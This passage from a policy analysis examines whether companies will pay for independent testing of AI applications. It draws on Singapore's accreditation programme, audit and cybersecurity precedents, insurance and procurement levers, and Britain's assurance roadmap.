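Buyers could also confuse the programme with another Singaporean scheme. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) concerns an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company could meet that standard and still have a chatbot that gives wrong answers.

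### Could the standards come too early?

Standards can spread mistakes as well as good practice. In the Starter Kit, for example, IMDA repeats Safeer Mohiuddin's figure of 10,000 prompts for catching very rare failures, which is about nine times too low, and cites the pilot report for it. The mistake barely affects the argument there, but a tester who relied on the figure would claim far too much confidence after a run with no failures.

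Even the vocabulary is unsettled. The pilot report treats red teaming and simulation as separate methods, while the Starter Kit counts both as red teaming. So two firms could truthfully say they had red-teamed a chatbot when only one had attacked it.

The guidelines are voluntary for deployers, but a testing firm that wants accreditation has a strong reason to follow them, even where it knows a better method. The early testers have an advantage. All five accredited firms took part in the pilot, IMDA drew on the pilot when it wrote the Starter Kit, and the Foundation now uses the Starter Kit to assess applicants. The Foundation also offers accredited firms the chance to help shape future standards. Practitioners probably know the most about what works, but they may favour methods they already sell.

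The main reply is that IMDA and the Foundation expect to keep changing the rules. IMDA calls version 1.0 a first step and advises users to look for newer benchmarks, and yearly renewal lets the Foundation hold firms to updated criteria. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo said of standards that "these are still very early days". Waiting also has a drawback, because companies are already buying tests and have little to judge them by.

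It would be safer to standardise what testers report before standardising how they test. A report could state how the tester chose the test cases, how many there were, exactly what each metric means, how often the automated judge was wrong, and how uncertain the result is. Results for different applications would still not be directly comparable, but a buyer could see why they differed. Testers could also try new methods without hiding weak ones.

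The Foundation could check competence more directly by giving several firms the same application with faults planted in it, then counting how many faults each firm finds and how many false alarms it raises. Outside bodies check medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them all the same sample. The programme's published criteria do not mention such an exercise, and in the pilot even the two firms that tested Changi Airport's chatbot did different jobs. Firms could still use their own methods in such a trial, and the results would give buyers some evidence about which methods work.

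## Why companies would pay for testing that no law requires

Accreditation helps a deployer choose a tester, but only if the deployer already wants one. Singapore has no general law that makes companies test their AI applications, and IMDA's guidelines are voluntary. The AI Verify Foundation says one aim of the pilot was to lay the foundations for a "viable assurance market". Such a market needs customers who will pay for tests without a government programme to bring them in.

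### What a deployer gets

In Squirro's *What is Trust in AI?*, an undated podcast from his time at TruEra, Kundu explained why companies want proof that AI works. He said the public mostly feared misuse of data and algorithms, while banks, insurers and manufacturers worried about whether AI worked at least as well as what they already used. A steel executive had asked him to imagine the cost if machine learning set a blast furnace to the wrong temperature. A company like that can keep using human staff or older statistical models, and will do so until somebody shows that the AI is better. Testing therefore pays for itself by letting a company use AI that it would otherwise avoid.

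This argument may be weaker for generative AI than for the models Kundu was selling software to test. He noted in the same interview that image recognition and language processing had spread faster partly because they had no established rivals. If a chatbot does something the company could not do before, there is no existing method it has to outperform, and the company may launch it without much proof.

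A test can also help persuade colleagues. Kundu said technical experts' trust in a model "counts for nothing" if the people who must use it, pay for it, audit it or defend it to regulators do not trust it. At one bank, a monthly meeting on trustworthy AI had grown from 10 people to 150. A report from someone with no stake in the launch might shorten such meetings. But Kundu's remedy at the time was to automate testing within the company, which TruEra's software did.

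Kundu came closer to describing demand for outside testers in May 2025, when he told Yoo and Damazo-Santos (2025), in *Demand for AI testing accreditation growing, Singapore's AI Verify says*, that testers wanted to prove their credibility and that buyers and users wanted somebody to vouch for AI applications. By then he was running the organisation that hoped to meet this demand.

Testing firms give a different main reason. *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024), from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reports that British providers said customers most often came to them to protect their reputations. When an interviewer suggested to Kundu that companies mainly feared a scandal, he replied that people who thought this way did not understand the real problem. He may be right about what companies should worry about, even if the providers' customers worry more about their reputations. Those customers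 may be happy to pay for a flattering report, although they would need an accurate one to make their products reliable.

### The price, and reasons not to know

The pilot's participants did not publish prices. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours, so a test would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at an assumed $250 an hour. A bank can afford that, but each retest adds to the total, and the deployer's own experts also have to give up time.

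Other drawbacks may matter more. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) found that companies worry about exposing trade secrets or creating security risks when they let a tester in. The test may also be flawed. DSIT cites an estimate from the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

A company's reasonable decision not to test can also leave other people worse off. Suppose a test costs $40,000 in all and has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault that the company's own staff missed. If the fault would cost the company $500,000, the test is worth $25,000 to the company, so it won't buy it. If the same fault would also cost customers $2 million, the test is worth $125,000 to the company and its customers combined. The company has no financial reason to count its customers' losses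 unless those customers can sue, leave or complain to a regulator.

Fear of being sued may discourage companies from testing while it is rare, but encourage them to test once it is common. A report of a serious fault leaves a record, and the company then has to fix the fault, delay the launch, or go ahead and perhaps explain itself later to the lawyers of someone the application has harmed. A manager who never ordered a test can at least claim not to have known. That excuse gets weaker as testing becomes normal, because failing to test starts to look careless.

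Connecticut is trying to change this incentive. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five private verification organisations under a pilot, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Certification by one of these organisations would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

Customers request monitoring after launch less than any other assurance service, Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* (2026), a blog post for the non-profit Partnership on AI. Many seem to want help getting to launch more than ongoing checks afterwards.

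### Kundu's view and Singapore's policy

In Kundu's account, companies would pay for testing out of self-interest. He told Squirro that the leading regulators and the leading adopters of AI were "exactly in the same place" on what made AI good. In the same conversation, he did not call for a law requiring companies to test.

IMDA is less confident that companies will test voluntarily. Its early 2026 article, *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World*, quotes Lee Gang, whose firm ELGO AI develops and hosts AI systems. Lee said that most providers "just develop and launch" and that "maybe one out of ten even asks how to evaluate properly". This was one businessman's impression, not a survey finding, but IMDA concluded from it that safety "cannot rely on individual providers doing the right thing voluntarily".

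IMDA's answer is to treat assurance as infrastructure rather than to regulate. It supplies free tools, guidelines and government backing that makes a test more credible. Lee said that clients ask how they can know an evaluation is credible, and that IMDA's backing reassures them. This should help companies that already want a test but are put off by the trouble or the uncertainty. It's less clear whether it affects the nine in ten providers who, Lee guesses, never ask.

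According to the AI Verify Foundation, the pilot's participants wanted testing standards linked to regulators' positions where that made sense, for instance on the use of LLM judges. A company would have more reason to buy a test if it knew its regulator would accept the method.

### The comparison with financial audit

Kundu compared AI testing with software testing. Others prefer to compare it with financial auditing, which Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* calls "perhaps the closest analogy". Most of what makes an audit useful is missing or incomplete in AI testing.

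An AI tester often has to help the client decide what counts as a mistake, whereas a financial auditor checks accounts against published accounting rules. A deployer can also change its chatbot the day after the test, while a company's accounts describe a year that has ended.

Auditors pass exams and hold licences that they can lose. Singapore now accredits testing firms, but an individual AI tester has no comparable licence to lose. Auditors are also more exposed to lawsuits from people who didn't hire them. US investors can sue an auditor over false accounts in a share offering, even though the company hired the auditor. A patient harmed by a hospital chatbot would probably find it much harder to sue the firm that tested the chatbot, since the firm made its promises to the hospital.

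History gives reason to doubt that demand for testing will arise by itself. Fathom argues that assurance professions usually developed in response to market failures and crises. Many large American companies hired auditors before the law required it, because investors and lenders wanted them to, but others chose not to. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934, passed after the stock market had crashed, made audits compulsory for companies that sold shares to the public. Investors could also press for audits by refusing to hand over their money, and most people who use a hospital's or a bank's AI application have no such leverage.

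The client's control of the fee is also a problem, even when the law requires testing. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, ignored signs of fraud rather than risk upsetting a valuable client, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. Andersen failed even though it had licensed accountants, established rules and a legal duty. Congress responded in 2002 by barring auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and by creating a public body to inspect auditors.

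A requirement to test could make the conflict of interest worse, because companies that never wanted a test would look for an easy one. The Institute for Law & AI objects to schemes like Connecticut's partly because developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. Tech Policy Press proposes pooled funding, so that an assessor doesn't depend on the company it assesses. That could suit a few large developers of general-purpose models, but it would be harder to organise for thousands of applications. For those, it would be simpler for the customer or the insurer to choose the tester and the deployer to pay.

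The conflict is mild when only the client relies on the results, but it becomes serious when the client shows the report to customers, courts or regulators.

### The comparison with cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a more hopeful precedent, because much of the demand for testing comes from other companies. A large customer may refuse to share data with a supplier that cannot show a security certificate or a recent penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into its systems. Many businesses that handle card data must run such tests at least once a year because their contracts bind them to the payment card industry's security standard. Insurers ask about security before they offer cover, and regulators require testing in some sectors.

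The result is a large industry. DSIT's *Assuring a responsible future for AI* (2024) puts the value of cybersecurity assurance to the British economy at nearly £4 billion. So a market for testing can grow without a general law requiring everyone to test.

Constant criminal attacks, and laws in many countries that make companies disclose serious data breaches, helped cybersecurity by showing managers what happens to firms with poor security. AI testing mostly lacks both. When a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, the customer may never find out, and the company may have no duty to tell anyone. Disclosure laws can therefore create demand for testing without requiring it. In a poll at the workshop Pratt describes, 41% of respondents chose greater transparency, through public registers of AI uses and incident reporting, as one of the most promising ways to raise demand.

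Software companies can also learn about faults from outsiders they never hired. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* points to reporting channels, legal protections and "bug bounties" (rewards for finding faults), and argues that general-purpose AI lacks equivalents. A bounty partly solves the payment conflict, because the tester earns money by reporting faults. But bounties reward individual finds, and a deployer also needs to know how often the application fails.

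The comparison is less encouraging on certification. DSIT cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. A chatbot's underlying model could change before such a certificate arrived.

### The companies that stay away

The main objection to a voluntary market is that the companies most in need of testing are the least likely to buy it. Careless companies will launch without testing, so the ones that pay for it will be careful companies that have already tried hard to remove faults. We can't use the pilot to judge this objection, because all 17 of its deployers volunteered.

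People in the field mostly agree that demand is weak. Pratt calls demand for outside assurance "currently low" and blames unclear regulatory expectations, limited awareness of the risks and of what testers offer, and fears about exposing proprietary systems. At the workshop, 52% of attendees named low demand as one of the biggest gaps. Legislation was the most popular remedy, chosen by 46% of 76 respondents. The respondents had chosen to attend a workshop on AI assurance, so the poll is weak evidence of what deployers think. Many respondents might also gain from a law that brought them customers. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace* (2025) reports that people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also saw too little incentive without regulation and liability.

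In economic theory, vendors could come to publish test results without a law. If tests are cheap and buyers know about them, the best vendors will publish their results, and buyers will grow suspicious of everyone else. The best of the remaining vendors then gain by publishing too, and so on until only the worst publish nothing. But this depends on buyers noticing when a vendor hasn't published and finding it suspicious. At the moment a vendor has plenty of innocent reasons not to publish, including cost, confidentiality and the lack of a common score. Changi General Hospital tested its colonoscopy application but kept the accuracy figures private. Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* argues that vendors currently have no credible way to distinguish good systems from weak ones. This seems right, although Resaro sells testing and so has an interest in the claim.

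More practically, someone other than the deployer can insist on a test. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence (the checks investors make before committing money) should work alongside regulation.

Procurement looks the most promising in the near term. A hospital group that buys a chatbot can make an outside test a condition of the contract and choose the tester itself, which also reduces the payment conflict. Governments buy a lot of software and could do the same. Such conditions would apply even to careless vendors, if they want the business. They wouldn't apply to a company that builds its own application, and a small clinic has little power to make demands of a large supplier.

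Insurers have good reason to want honest tests because their own money is at stake. The start-up AIUC combines standards, audits and insurance for AI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a podcast whose host has invested in the company. AIUC hopes to avoid a race to the bottom like the one among credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. But Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* (2026) warns that insurance is "not a ready-made lever", because insurers first need a more developed assurance industry. It also predicts that insurance will deal mainly with legal liability. A deployer would then have little to insure if the victims of an AI mistake couldn't sue.

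Insurers also need data. Suppose 2% of untested applications lead to a claim each year, and testing halves that rate. An insurer would need a year's records on about 2,300 tested and 2,300 untested applications to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Singapore's pilot and Sandbox together cover 30 applications. Even with enough records, the insurer might attribute fewer claims to testing when the cause was that the customers were careful.

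Sector regulators can reach companies that buyers and insurers miss. A bank regulator could require the formal validation that Krishan Kumar Sharma of Citi has proposed, but banks could use in-house teams to do it. That would increase testing, which is what matters to the public, but wouldn't necessarily create more work for outside firms.

### Britain's roadmap and AVERI

Britain is also trying to build a market without a general requirement to test. DSIT's 2025 roadmap names four obstacles: the uncertain quality of assurance services, a shortage of skills, testers' limited access to information, and too little innovation. It offers an £11 million innovation fund and support for a new profession. DSIT preferred these measures to accrediting firms because it judged the market too immature. Singapore went ahead with accreditation about a year later.

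The obstacles in Britain mostly affect testers' ability to do good work, rather than demand for their services. DSIT estimates that the AI assurance market was worth £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. That would require growth of about 30% a year. Third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market, so even if the forecast is right, much of the growth could go to in-house testing and software.

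AVERI, a US non-profit, wants outsiders to examine the companies that build the most advanced models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage launched it. Fathom is one of its funders. According to the law and policy site Lawfare, AVERI wants auditors to assess the whole organisation instead of one model at a time. It proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels", from basic transparency up to verification strong enough to support a treaty. Brundage also discussed what Lawfare calls the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. An auditor who can examine the company is more likely to catch that kind of cheating than one who sees only the test results.

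Such an audit might show whether a developer protects its models from theft or reports its safety results honestly, but it would not show whether a hospital's chatbot works. That would take an application test, which would reveal little about the developer's security.

Brundage told Fortune that investors putting millions or billions of dollars into AI companies might demand audits. A leading developer that went public without audits could face shareholder lawsuits or action by the US securities regulator if a failure hurt its share price. This pressure could be strong for a few developers that depend on outside money, but it is much weaker for a hospital, or for a bank where one chatbot is a tiny part of the business.

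However, an advanced model could conceivably do more damage than its developer could pay for. The Cognitive Revolution's host, though enthusiastic about AIUC, accepts that the market may not be able to insure against the largest risks. Brundage said that regulation or international agreements could also force developers to hire auditors. Most harms from a bank's or a hospital's application are small enough for a contract or an insurance policy to cover, so voluntary demand for testing is more likely there than for the most powerful models.
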